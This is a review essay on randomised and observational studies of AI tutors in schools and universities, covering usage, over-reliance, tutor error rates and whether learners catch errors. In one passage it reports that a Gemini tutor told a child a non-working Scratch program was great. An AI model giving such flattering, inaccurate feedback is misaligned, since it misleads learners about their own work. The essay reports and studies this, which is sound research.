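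The case against the tutor isn't conclusive. The earlier study found that weaker students gained less per hour, yet the Tennessee students, who were all behind, did nearly as well per hour as the most efficient classes. Oreopoulos and Low credit the supervised sessions, but the tutor may have contributed too. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, correctly reports that the trial found no extra benefit from AI, but the trial couldn't have measured one directly because it had no group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo.

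*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) describes a direct comparison in the same district. More than 6,000 middle-school students used a different practice program, some with AI support and some without. The AI group worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions. Oreopoulos and Low write that in their companion experiment in the district, AI help made students more accurate on the next question but had only a small, imprecisely estimated effect on a short test a week later. So the tutor may help a little when students use it, which would fit both studies.

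The program costs about $15 per student per year, which is still good value for a school that already staffs remedial sessions. Intensive human tutoring has much larger effects, about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations a year, but costs several thousand dollars per student.

### An assistant for half of thirty instructors

The Maryland trial found harm instead of a small benefit. Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors in the autumn of 2025 (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). The provost, who co-wrote the study, asked for it before making the assistant available to all 40,000 students, according to Barshay's *Same researcher, opposite results* (2026).

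The tool, called the Virtual Study Assistant, was a chatbot inside the university's online course system. When a student asked a question, the chatbot searched materials the instructor had selected, such as readings and lecture recordings, and used GPT-4o to write a reply based on what it found. By default it answered directly, but instructors could switch it to a tutor mode that guided students towards the answer. Only two instructors were using tutor mode at the end of the term.

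Within each group of courses, the researchers randomly chose which instructors, rather than which students, got the assistant. University of Maryland's *AI Pilot Research Study*, the call for volunteers, required at least two instructors of the same course to agree to take part before the draw, though the final sample also included some groups of similar courses. Barshay reports that 15 of the 30 instructors got the assistant. Randomising instructors avoids giving the tool to only half the students in a class, who could share it with the other half.

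| Outcome, sections of the same course | Difference with the assistant |
|---|---|
| Final grade | −0.37 SD |
| Pages viewed in the online course system | −0.37 SD |
| Days active in the system | −0.51 SD |
| Participation in online activities | −0.90 SD |

Participation means discussion posts, assignments and quizzes that the system records. Across all courses, including those matched only with similar ones, grades fell by 0.29 SD, and participation fell by about as much as in the table. Homework scores either didn't change or got worse.

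These effects are very large. A drop of 0.37 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th, and it is more than twice the size of the gain from adaptive homework in Taipei.

### Why 2,379 students are fewer than they seem

Students of the same instructor get the same lectures and deadlines, and often the same person marks their work. Suppose two people teach introductory statistics, and a coin toss gives the assistant to the one who marks more severely. Students in that section will get lower grades, and the assistant will appear to be responsible. With hundreds of instructors, such differences would nearly cancel out, but with 15 on each side they may not.

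A standard formula shows how much precision this costs. With about 79 students per instructor, and on the assumption that 10% of the variation in grades is between instructors:

equivalent number of students = 2,379 / (1 + 78 × 0.10) ≈ 270

The trial would then be about as precise as one that randomised 270 students individually. The 10% figure is a guess, but the published results suggest that the precision was no better. The estimate of −0.29 SD was significant only at the 10% level, so its 95% confidence interval must run from a loss of roughly 0.6 SD to about zero. The comparison within the same course gives clearer evidence of a loss, but it uses only some of the instructors. The abstract of an October 2026 version of the paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gives only the larger figure for grades.

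The fall in participation may also reflect differences in what instructors assigned, since that largely determines how often students post, submit work and take quizzes online. A class with a weekly online quiz will have more recorded participation than one that hands in problem sets on paper, whatever the students think of the chatbot. If, by chance, a few more of the instructors who set online quizzes were in the control group, the chatbot would appear to have reduced participation even if it had no effect.

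### How an unused chatbot could lower grades

Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, makes a more basic objection. Only about 15% of students who had access to the assistant ever used it, and about 40% of those used it once. Most courses had almost no use at all. If the assistant harmed only the students who used it, the harm to each of them must have been enormous:

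0.29 / 0.15 ≈ 1.9 SD

That would drop a typical student to about the 3rd percentile, often after a single session. The same calculation for participation gives an absurdly large effect of about 6 SD. The assistant's answers can't have done this much harm.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant displaced other learning activities. In their survey, students who used it were more likely than non-users to report asking their instructor fewer questions. Students asked for information, explanations or solutions in 73.8% of requests, practiced or prepared for tests in 11.3%, and asked for feedback on their own work in only 0.7%. This plausibly describes how a few students used the assistant, but it can't explain a large drop in the class average when most students never opened it.

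According to the University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*, the findings held even for students who had access to the tool but didn't use it. If so, something other than conversations with the tool must have changed. Students may have taken the official chatbot as a sign that AI was welcome in the course and turned to ChatGPT instead. Liu and colleagues also say that readers should take the wider AI environment into account. Or instructors may have offered less help because they expected the assistant to provide it. These effects would have to be large to lower grades this much. Chance differences between instructors seem at least as likely to explain a good part of the result.

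Bartanen thinks one could reasonably dismiss the findings on these grounds, but that goes a little too far. The estimates are probably exaggerated, yet they still make a substantial benefit from access unlikely, which is useful for a university to know when deciding whether to offer such a tool to everyone.

The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students, whose parents didn't complete college, as for others. Both groups were in the same sections, so a harsh grader would have affected both, and chance differences between sections are less likely to explain the gap between the groups than the overall loss. But harsh grading may hurt less prepared students more. The researchers also compared several other groups and generally found limited evidence of differences, which makes it more likely that this one large gap arose by chance. The result is a good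 reason to study first-generation students in the next trial.

### Two problems a week in Arizona

Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, also studied Goblins, a math practice site with an AI tutor that chats, speaks and draws on a virtual whiteboard. Schools in Deer Valley, Arizona, made it available to 6,000 middle-school students in 2025–26. Barshay reports that students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end math test than similar students who used it less or not at all.

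This association does not show what effect Goblins had. As with the talkative students on MAIC, those who practised more may have been more motivated to begin with. Teachers were also encouraged to assign Goblins to struggling students, which could have made the association weaker. Accelerate, the non-profit organisation that commissioned the study, equates 0.11 SD with about three months of learning, a conversion with the same weaknesses as the one for Taipei. Accelerate hopes to commission a randomised trial.

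The study is more informative about how much students used Goblins. Half of them reached two problems a week, which is unusual for learning software. Teachers chose the problems, and students could talk to a cartoon version of their teacher in eight languages, including English and Spanish. Liu thinks the voice and avatar made students want to use Goblins. But only 6% used it for half an hour a week, a more common recommendation for such software, so whether the site had an engagement problem depends on which threshold one uses.

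Few students use a learning program as much as its makers recommend, which researchers call the "five percent problem". A reading tutor in two US school districts got even less use. Students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, according to LA School Report, instead of the planned two half-hour sessions. In Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), one of the researchers said that use never came close enough to the intended amount to find out whether the tutor works.

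| Tutor | What students had to do | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Khanmigo | Practise in a daily session; the chat was optional | About 30 minutes of practice a week; the median student wrote to the tutor on a third of practice days |
| Maryland assistant | Nothing | About 15% ever used it |
| Reading tutor | Two half-hour sessions a week, in principle | About 2 and 5 minutes a week |
| Goblins | Problems the teacher assigned, in classes that used it | Half solved two problems a week; 6% spent half an hour a week |

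Students seem to do the work a teacher assigns and supervises, but skip most of the optional conversation. Adding people to encourage them may not solve the problem. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in which human tutors got children to use a reading platform more, but the children's reading didn't improve.

Khan told Chalkbeat that the Tennessee results had highlighted "how much motivation matters". Motivation is part of the explanation, but confused students often can't put their confusion into a question. A system that detects the error and asks the first question would remove that obstacle, but students who only want to finish the exercise would still have little reason to answer.

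### Fifty-two papers, most of them about other settings

By March 2026, researchers at Stanford's SCALE Initiative had reviewed more than 800 papers on AI in schools and found 20 with strong causal evidence. None of the studies of student tools took place in a US school. Their November update, by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, includes 52 causal papers, five of them new studies of student tools in US schools. SCALE still advises against assuming that the findings apply to US schools in general.

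The update added papers published between October 2025 and June 2026, so the Khanmigo paper, dated August, came too late. The Maryland paper did too, and it is about a university anyway. The review includes both randomised trials and quasi-experiments, which use an existing comparison group instead of creating one at random. The Goblins study would need a stronger design to be included, because it mainly compares students who practised more with students who practised less.

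Earlier trials were mostly too short to see whether students keep using a tutor, and too small to detect the effects that large trials find. Chung and colleagues looked at 44 studies of ChatGPT's effect on learning from a published meta-analysis. Only 13 lasted longer than eight weeks. The median study had about 36 students in each group, and roughly 89% of comparisons had fewer than 100. With 36 students per group, the smallest true effect that a simple trial has an 80% chance of detecting is:

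2.8 × √(2 / 36) ≈ 0.66 SD

The 2.8 is the sum of the 1.96 and 0.84 used for the Toronto experiment. Detecting an effect of 0.15 SD, as in Taipei, would take about 700 students per group, though adjusting for earlier test scores reduces the number.

Small trials also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. If a tutor's true effect is 0.15 SD, a trial with 36 students per group will reach statistical significance in its favour only when chance raises the measured effect to at least 0.46 SD, three times the true effect. If journals and companies mostly publish significant results, readers will see large effects even though the typical tutor has a small one.

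Some of the larger effects in earlier work may be real and come from different conditions. Oreopoulos and Low mention a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp that raised scores by 0.36 SD in Ghanaian schools, where students used it in two sessions a week during school time. They also mention a Harvard physics course in which an AI tutor roughly doubled what students learned in a lesson, as measured by a test right afterwards. In both cases, the lesson consisted of working with the tutor, while in Tennessee the tutor was an extra that students could skip.

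Selective publication is easier to fix than low use. In *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026), Accelerate promises a synopsis of every study of classroom AI that it commissioned for 2025–26, including those with disappointing or inconclusive results.

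## Practice with AI help and tests without it in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Students had an AI tutor open for a whole practice period, and those with an ordinary chatbot did worse on the exam that followed. The experiment used GPT-4, which is now an old model. The journal PNAS published the paper in 2025, and it became the starting point for much of the debate about whether AI help makes students weaker.

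### Three ways to practise the same problems

Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked on practice problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

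Only the practice period differed between classes. One group used textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which looked the same but had more detailed instructions. Both chatbots were single models, so the experiment isn't evidence about teams of agents.

The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes the instructions given to GPT Base and GPT Tutor for one problem, which asks for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. GPT Base received the problem and instructions to tutor the student and follow the student's requests carefully. If a student asked for the answer, it usually gave one. GPT Tutor also received the correct solution and the teachers' notes on common mistakes, such as taking the slope to be 2 instead of 2/3. Its instructions were to ask for the student's work before helping, start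 with small hints, and never give the full solution.

| Average score out of 100 | No AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with any AI help available | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam, without help | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

During practice, students using GPT Base scored 48% higher than students working without AI, and students using GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the students who had practised without AI, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as them.

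The 17% loss is relative to a low average score and amounts to 5.4 points out of 100, or about 0.2 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1 to 10 points. The simpler, preregistered comparison gives a loss of 3.5 points, or 11%. The harm is therefore fairly well established for this setting, but its size is less certain than the 17% figure suggests. For GPT Tutor, the interval runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2, so a benefit as large as the one from adaptive homework in Taipei is unlikely.

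Students misjudged how AI affected their exam performance. In a survey after each exam, the GPT Base group rated their learning and exam performance about the same as the group without AI. The GPT Tutor group thought they had done significantly better, but they hadn't. Both AI groups were also willing to give up more exam time for access to the chatbot.

### From an easy answer to a weaker test

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch". This is a case of over-reliance, the use of AI help in place of one's own thinking or checking. The full explanation has four steps:

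1. The student gets an answer easily.
2. The student puts less effort into the problem.
3. The finished problem gives the student a false sense of mastery.
4. The student does worse on a test without help.

The chat records support the first step. In each session, 49% to 68% of first messages in the GPT Base group copied out the question or asked for the answer. Students using GPT Tutor increasingly tried the problem themselves, and by the fourth session their most common first message was an attempted answer.

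The drop in effort is an inference, because nobody observed how hard students were thinking. GPT-4's arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its wrong methods did. High-school students should be able to catch many arithmetic errors, so the similar effect suggests that they were copying.

The surveys show that students misjudged their results, but not that false confidence caused the loss. Students answered the survey after the exam, and they took the exam straight after practice, so there was no study time in between for them to skip because they felt ready. False confidence could do more damage at home, where students decide for themselves when to stop studying.

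The lower exam scores are the best-supported part of the account because the researchers assigned access at random. However, GPT-4 might also have lowered scores by teaching students wrong methods. When the researchers repeatedly asked GPT Base for answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. It used a wrong method in 42% of its answers and made an arithmetic error in 8%. The Hechinger Report also raised these errors as a possible cause of the lower scores.

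To separate the two explanations, Bastani and colleagues estimated how the exam loss varied with GPT-4's error rate on the matching practice problem. They found no significant effect of wrong methods and took this as support for the crutch explanation. Their estimates put the loss at 3.5 points when GPT-4 makes no errors, with up to 2.9 more for wrong methods and 9.9 more for arithmetic errors. With the average error rates, this gives:

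3.5 + 0.42 × 2.9 + 0.08 × 9.9 ≈ 5.5 points

On these figures, roughly two-thirds of the loss would have occurred even if every answer had been right. But none of the three estimates is statistically significant at the 5% level, so the split is only a rough guide.

### When the answers are right

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran newer experiments that avoided the problem of wrong answers. Some adults had access to GPT-5 while solving fraction problems. The assistant had the correct solutions, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then took the assistant away without warning and set three more problems.

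In the larger of the two fraction experiments, with 585 people in the analysis, those who had access to the assistant solved 71% of the final problems, while those who worked alone solved 77%. This is good evidence that easy answers can weaken later performance even when they are correct. However, the session lasted only about 15 minutes, and people's pay didn't depend on their answers.

The evidence that people gave up more easily is weaker. In the larger experiment, people who had used the assistant skipped 10% of the final problems and the others skipped 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was wider in the first experiment (20% against 11%), but there the researchers excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and weak participants could pass this check by copying from the AI.

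In the larger experiment, 61% of people with access said they mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%. This fits the idea that copying causes the harm, but people chose how to use the assistant. The few who said they hadn't used it solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who never had access. Since neither group used help, the non-users were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, and the people who asked for answers may have been less so.

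Researchers looked for the same pattern in ordinary schoolwork on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. According to FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, they compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graphing problems, which are harder to give to one. Between ChatGPT's release and late 2025, the time high-school students spent on word problems fell by 31%, while time on graphing problems hardly changed.

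After ChatGPT's release, college students who practised in ALEKS before retaking a placement test also got more word problems right in unsupervised practice than students had before. But in the supervised test, scores on word problems fell from about 80% to 60%, with no similar fall on graphing problems. The researchers couldn't see whether anyone was using AI, but a general decline in mathematics skills wouldn't explain why scores fell only on word problems.

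### Hints prevented the loss but added no gain

GPT Tutor is the main evidence for the claim that better design solves the problem, because it avoided most or all of the harm. But it both withheld answers and had the correct solutions, so the experiment can't show which of these protected students.

It is also puzzling that students more than doubled their practice scores but learned nothing extra. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* suggests they may have lost interest once they realised that the tutor wouldn't give answers. The chat records make this unlikely, since students sent GPT Tutor more messages than GPT Base and spent 13% more time with it. Perhaps the hints gave too much help. GPT Tutor could supply the next step when a student was stuck, so a student could finish a problem without ever deciding what to do next.

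A course in mathematical proof produced a similar result. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, gave a randomly chosen group of the 148 university students early access to two AI tools. One highlighted weak points in a student's written proof. The other was a chatbot instructed to ask guiding questions, though it gave the answer to students who kept asking.

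Homework scores during this period averaged 99.6% with the tools and 96.6% without them, while exam scores didn't differ significantly. By the previous section's formula for small trials, an experiment of this size would usually detect only an effect of about 0.46 SD or more, so it could have missed a loss like the one in Turkey, or a useful gain.

After everyone had access, students who used the chatbot more scored lower on the next midterm exam, even when the researchers took earlier exam scores into account. Students with little confidence in their ability also used it more, so chatbot use may have been a sign of difficulty rather than its cause. Use of the proof reviewer was not linked to lower scores. The difference may come from the tool's design, since students had to write a proof before the reviewer could comment on it. In interviews, five of 19 students worried about relying on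 the tools, and one said easy access to information made them forget things.

*Beyond Access* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from an undergraduate statistics course. Students with guided AI help had the highest average on all three quizzes taken without help. On the quiz with the clearest difference, they scored 23 points higher than students without AI and 16 points higher than students with unrestricted AI. The 95% intervals were very wide, from 5 to 39 points for the first comparison and from about zero to 33 for the second. The differences on the final exam were in the same direction, but chance could explain them.

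### A reason to understand the mistake

If students copy answers because it lets them move on, a tutor could make copying less useful. *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, the Tennessee comparison mentioned in the previous section, tested this idea. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) issued it as a working paper in 2026, and coauthor Alp Sungu had also worked on the Turkish experiment. Students used a practice website called NUMI for one class period and took a four-question test a week later.

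The researchers randomly assigned each student to practise with or without an AI tutor. They also randomly assigned some students to a mastery rule, which required three correct answers in a row before moving on. A student under this rule could get help with one question but still had to solve the next. Students without the AI saw a worked solution after a mistake, whereas the AI took students through the problem with questions and explanations.

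Without AI, the mastery rule raised the share of students who got three answers right in a row by 28.7 percentage points, but it didn't improve their results a week later. A short run of right answers may have been a poor sign of lasting knowledge because some students reached the target by guessing or by getting used to one type of question.

The AI seemed to help students recover from mistakes. Among students under the mastery rule, those with the AI got the next answer after a mistake right 8.5 percentage points more often. They also took almost three minutes longer to reach a right answer.

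A week later, 40.2% of the AI group correctly answered the test question on the first exercise they had practised, compared with 37.0% of the group without AI. The 3.2-point difference isn't quite statistically significant (p = .065). It is close to the benefit of practising that exercise at all, which was only about 4 points after one lesson.

The result also comes from a single question. The researchers had good reasons to focus on it, because the AI group had less time left for later exercises. But the main comparison in their analysis plan, *NUMI, Mastery Learning, and Short-Duration Math Practice* (2026), was the difference between each student's results on practised and unpractised topics. On that measure, the estimated extra benefit of combining AI with the mastery rule was small and too imprecise to establish a gain. The experiment shows that AI can change how students deal with mistakes,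 but it provides only weak evidence that they remember more.

### Four responses to the same mistake

The NBER experiment combined several kinds of AI help. *Turning Errors into Successes*, the November 2026 experiment, separates two of them. The researchers recruited 400 adults who couldn't yet write an equation for a fencing problem and gave them three practice problems. After each attempt, participants got one of four kinds of feedback.

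One problem describes a rectangular yard with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate that needs no fence. The correct equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500, but one person wrote x + 2y = 500. The first group saw only the correct equation. The second also got a standard explanation and a diagram, and the third got all of this plus a few sentences on their own error. The fourth had Socratic tutoring, in which an AI asked questions until they found the equation or ran out of turns. The AI asked the person who wrote x + 2y = 500 about the perimeter without a gate, then how much the gate would remove, and the person corrected the equation.

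| Feedback | Score on harder versions of the practice problems | Practice time | Rated helpfulness, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 41% | 6.8 minutes | 4.2 |
| Standard explanation | 48% | 6.8 minutes | 4.4 |
| Standard explanation plus the person's own error | 42% | 7.3 minutes | 4.8 |
| Socratic tutoring | 54% | 13.3 minutes | 5.0 |

Students who had Socratic tutoring scored 9 points higher than the average of the two explanation groups (0.24 SD, p = .048), although the researchers had predicted no benefit. But much of that lead comes from the low score of the group that read about their own errors. Compared with the standard explanation group alone, the lead is about 6 points, and a rough calculation from the published averages suggests that chance would produce a gap this large about one time in four.

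The advantage also didn't extend to two other test questions, one on a type of fence people hadn't practised and one that combined several features. People took the test right after the lesson. Spending the extra six minutes on more practice problems might have helped just as much.

People who read about their own error rated the feedback as more helpful than did people who saw only the correct answer, but the two groups scored almost the same. An explanation that fits the learner's mistake may feel more useful than it is, which could mislead designers who rely on user satisfaction.

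Still, Socratic tutoring seems a better way to reduce over-reliance than refusing to answer. It began only after the learner had made an attempt, didn't require the learner to ask for help, and made the learner produce the correction. People also found it less frustrating than the explanations, even though it took longer.

### More agents could mean more help or more effort

A team of agents can offer more help than a single tutor, which could make over-reliance worse. Suppose the tutor withholds the answer from the girl with the fraction problem, but a classmate agent posts a full solution. She can wait for the other agents to correct any mistakes and then copy the result. However carefully the designer wrote the tutor's instructions, they don't keep her from getting the answer if another agent gives it away.

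Separate agents could also make students do more of the work themselves. A planning agent can require an attempt before a hint, as ES-LLMs does, and a checking agent can block a hint that gives away the solution. Another agent could track how often a student asks for help before trying. *A Theory-Guided LLM Pedagogical Agent Supporting Open-Ended STEM+C Learning* recommends that designers monitor how much students rely on the tutor while they work, instead of judging it only by whether students finish the task. But GPT Tutor kept students from doing worse on tests without AI help using one model and some notes from teachers, so a team would have to do better than that to justify its cost.

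Researchers have hardly tested which effect is stronger. The Toronto experiment with Bob, Alice and Charlie comes closest because it included a test without AI help, but it wasn't designed to measure reliance. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026), a paper on the same experiment, reports that people who had only the two AI classmates rated the test as easier than people without any agents did. Their scores weren't reliably higher, so the AI classmates may have raised their confidence more than their skill.

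A better test would give one group a single tutor and another group a team, with the same model, practice time and rules on giving answers. Researchers could record how often students tried a problem before getting help, ask how well they expected to do, and test them without AI help a week later. If students with the team tried fewer problems on their own first and expected higher scores than students with the single tutor, the extra agents would be adding to the problem that Bastani and colleagues found with a single tutor.

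## Wrong explanations, whether learners notice, and agents that check

Students who copy a chatbot's answers also copy its mistakes. The ordinary chatbot in the Turkish experiment solved about half of the practice problems correctly. In a study published in 2024, Zachary Pardos and Shreya Bhandari of the University of California, Berkeley, had ChatGPT write worked solutions to use as hints. About a third were wrong, according to The Hechinger Report, with error rates from 25% in basic algebra to 47% in intermediate algebra. Those rates are out of date, because models have become much better at school mathematics and developers often give the tutor the correct answer. Tutors still make mistakes, even when they are given the answer.

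### How often tutors are wrong

*Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examines the feedback that 70 students got on a mock statistics exam at the University of Munich in January 2024. GPT-4 wrote a message about each answer, using the lecturer's solution and marking scheme. One researcher read all 2,389 messages, and a second checked the ones the first had flagged. They found at least one error in 167 messages, or 6.99%. They defined errors broadly, counting anything that might confuse a first-semester student, including a mistranslated word.

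Most of the faulty messages (137 of 167) went to students who had answered incorrectly, the ones who most needed a good explanation. About 11% of the feedback on wrong answers contained an error, compared with 2.6% of the feedback on right answers.

A rate of 7% per message adds up over a session. If errors are independent, the chance that 20 messages contain at least one is:

1 − 0.93²⁰ ≈ 0.77

However, the Munich errors weren't independent. Two of the 38 questions produced 64 of the faulty messages, and 13 questions produced none. On one of the two worst questions, GPT-4 took its figures from an earlier table instead of the new one. On the other, a variable recorded whether a household had any children, and GPT-4 treated it as the number of children. A student who works only on questions GPT-4 handles well might finish a session without seeing an error, while one who is stuck on an error-prone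 question could get the same wrong explanation repeatedly.

Some errors were easy to notice. Ten students correctly wrote that spending rises by 0.3021 euros for each extra euro of income, but GPT-4's feedback gave the right answer as 30 cents. Herklotz and colleagues worry more about fluent but misleading explanations of a concept, because beginners have little reason to doubt them. Of the students who took the exam and answered a later survey, 93% rated the feedback useful.

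More recent error rates depend a lot on the task and on what the researchers counted. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined 900 conversations between adults, mostly students, and 35 chatbots that college teachers had set up. A model judge found incorrect content in 91 of the conversations (10%). The chatbot wrote three or four of the seven messages in a typical conversation, so the error rate per reply was probably closer to 3%. The chatbots had much more trouble following their instructions, and in 53.8% of conversations they skipped a step that the teacher required.

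In language learning, *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (2026) reports that human raters accepted about 95% of AI explanations of grammar mistakes, including some that were useful but weak as teaching.

The highest recent rate comes from a classroom in Germany. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler, 2026), 23 children aged 9 to 13 talked to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash while they worked in Scratch, a language for building programs from coloured blocks. Gemini could see the child's screen and had a description of the task, but no solution.

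| Tutor | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with solutions, statistics exam | Messages with any error | 7.0% |
| Chatbots set up by college teachers | Conversations with incorrect content | 10.1% |
| Explanations of grammar mistakes | Explanations that raters rejected | About 5% |
| Gemini with a shared screen, Scratch | Replies with a central factual error | 17.0% |

Gemini was even worse at noticing the children's mistakes, missing 61.5% of them in the 603 replies where there was one to deal with. One child complained to someone nearby that the tutor had said it was great when told that the program didn't run properly. In a pilot without children, where a researcher worked in a quiet room and had described the problem at the start of each conversation, Gemini missed only 15.7% of mistakes. So a tutor can do well in a controlled test and much worse with real children,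 whose messages had a median length of six words.

### Two experiments that seem to disagree

An error does less damage if the learner catches it. *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested whether learners catch a chatbot's errors. The researchers built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics people were learning. The 177 participants, college students and other adults, could also use an online textbook and search engines. Every reply had a button for reporting a problem, and participants earned a small bonus for using it correctly.

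Even so, learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Their average accuracy on practice problems where the chatbot had made an error was 25 to 30%, compared with 60 to 66% for a group whose chatbot made no errors.

Some people may have noticed an error without reporting it, but the drop in accuracy suggests that most believed what they read. At that rate of detection, learners' vigilance offers little protection. With a 7% error rate, the chance of at least one unnoticed error in 20 messages is:

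1 − (1 − 0.07 × 0.85)²⁰ ≈ 0.71

That is only slightly below the 77% chance of meeting an error at all.

The practice scores measure performance rather than learning, because the chatbot was available while people worked. Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors harmed learning outcomes and people's confidence in their own ability. The study was quasi-experimental, so it's weaker evidence of causation than a fully randomised trial, but small differences between the groups are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points.

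*When LLMs Hallucinate*, by Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, reports a result that seems to contradict this. The researchers randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups and gave them twelve mathematics problems. One group got accurate AI feedback, one got feedback that was wrong half the time, one got feedback that was always wrong, and one got no feedback. The group with accurate feedback and the group whose feedback was always wrong both improved significantly from the pre-test to the post-test, and both improved more than the group without feedback. The researchers report no such gain for the group whose feedback was wrong half the time.

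Wrong explanations can still do harm. People whose feedback was always wrong were more confused than people without feedback and spent longer on the problems. They also gave the feedback lower accuracy ratings than people who had seen fewer errors. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and so thought harder. If so, they learned from their own extra work, and a tutor could get them to do that work without giving them wrong explanations.

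The errors were probably also easier to see. A learner who gets one wrong explanation after another soon has reason to distrust the source. Li's chatbot, by contrast, stated its errors in the same confident style as everything else, to people who were just learning the topic. An error rate of 50% may be worse than 100%, because each correct explanation makes the next wrong one more believable. Real tutors are right most of the time, so they are more like Li's chatbot than like one that is always wrong.

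The tests also differed. Steinbach and colleagues used the same two questions before and after each lesson, so anyone who had worked out the answer in between could repeat it. The group without feedback could do the same, so repetition alone doesn't explain the result, but the test didn't measure whether people could solve a new problem. Li's practice problems penalised anyone who applied the chatbot's false statement. Li's experiment is therefore the better guide to what happens when a usually reliable tutor makes a mistake.

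### Who misses errors

Learners in Li's study often decided whether to check a reply by asking whether it conflicted with what they already knew. This works for someone who knows the subject, but a beginner will rarely find a conflict. Others assumed the chatbot knew better than they did. Errors reduced accuracy more among women and among people who knew less about statistics. Non-native English speakers and people with less experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. In Steinbach's experiment, too, people with more prior knowledge were better at recognising inaccurate feedback.

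Weaker students are the least able to tell when an AI tutor is wrong, which makes it harder to use AI tutors to help them. Tiffany Li, who led the study, suggests introducing the chatbot later in a course, once students know the basics.

People do much better when their only task is to judge an answer. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 engineering students at Duke University four GPT-5.1 solutions to physics problems and asked whether each was correct. Two were wrong, and students rejected them in 70 of 76 judgments (92%). But they also rejected the two correct solutions in 16 of 76 (21%), so part of their success came from general suspicion. The students had also taken courses in the subject, unlike many of the learners in Li's study.

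The students at Duke who used AI most often were worse at judging the solutions, whereas in Li's study people with less chatbot experience reported fewer errors. People may learn from regular use what chatbots get wrong, or they may lose the habit of checking. Neither study can settle this, since both only compared people who already differed, and Duke's sample was small.

### Warnings and shorter replies

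The simplest response is to tell learners that the tutor can be wrong. The German children watched a video that explained this just before they used Gemini, and their teacher encouraged them to question doubtful replies. Afterwards, nine of the 23 still said they trusted its answers to always be correct. Only 4.4% of the children's remarks to it about the task were corrections, and some of those were about the tutor's pace.

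*Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief) reports a randomised experiment with 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo. A cartoon fox gave the students hints on pairs of equations. Some students read that the fox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance, while the others read only that they should pay careful attention to his messages. The warned students asked for more hints, 1.09 per step compared with 0.75. Error rates and time spent didn't differ significantly between the groups.

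Asking for more help from a source you have just been told to doubt is slightly odd, but the students may have wanted a second hint to check the first. Maddox used prewritten hints and never made a mistake, so the experiment can't show whether the warning would help anyone catch one. Cancelled classes also kept many students from taking the post-test, and the researchers don't report what anyone learned.

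*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested two changes to the chatbot itself. Shorter replies helped people detect errors of logic, perhaps because there was less text around the errors, but didn't lead people to consult other sources more. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, people adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed.

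If 7% of messages are wrong and every message carries a warning, 93 of every 100 warnings will be on correct messages. Learners may then ignore the warnings, or stop using the chatbot and lose its good explanations too. A useful warning would appear mainly on doubtful messages, which requires a way to identify them.

### Asking the same question ten times

One way to find errors is to ask a language model the same question several times and compare its answers, which can differ. In the Berkeley study, Pardos and Bhandari asked ChatGPT to solve each problem ten times, grouped the matching answers and kept the most common one. This is called majority voting, although the most common answer doesn't need more than half the votes.

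| Subject | Errors with one answer | Errors with the most common of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Basic algebra | 25% | 0% |
| Intermediate algebra | 47% | 2% |
| College algebra | 27% | 2% |
| Statistics | 29% | 13% |

Voting works well if the errors are independent. If a model is wrong a quarter of the time and answers nine times, the chance that five or more answers are wrong is about 4.9%. Even then, the right answer may still win if the wrong answers differ from one another. But if the model makes the same mistake every time, the wrong answer will win the vote. This may be why voting helped less in statistics.

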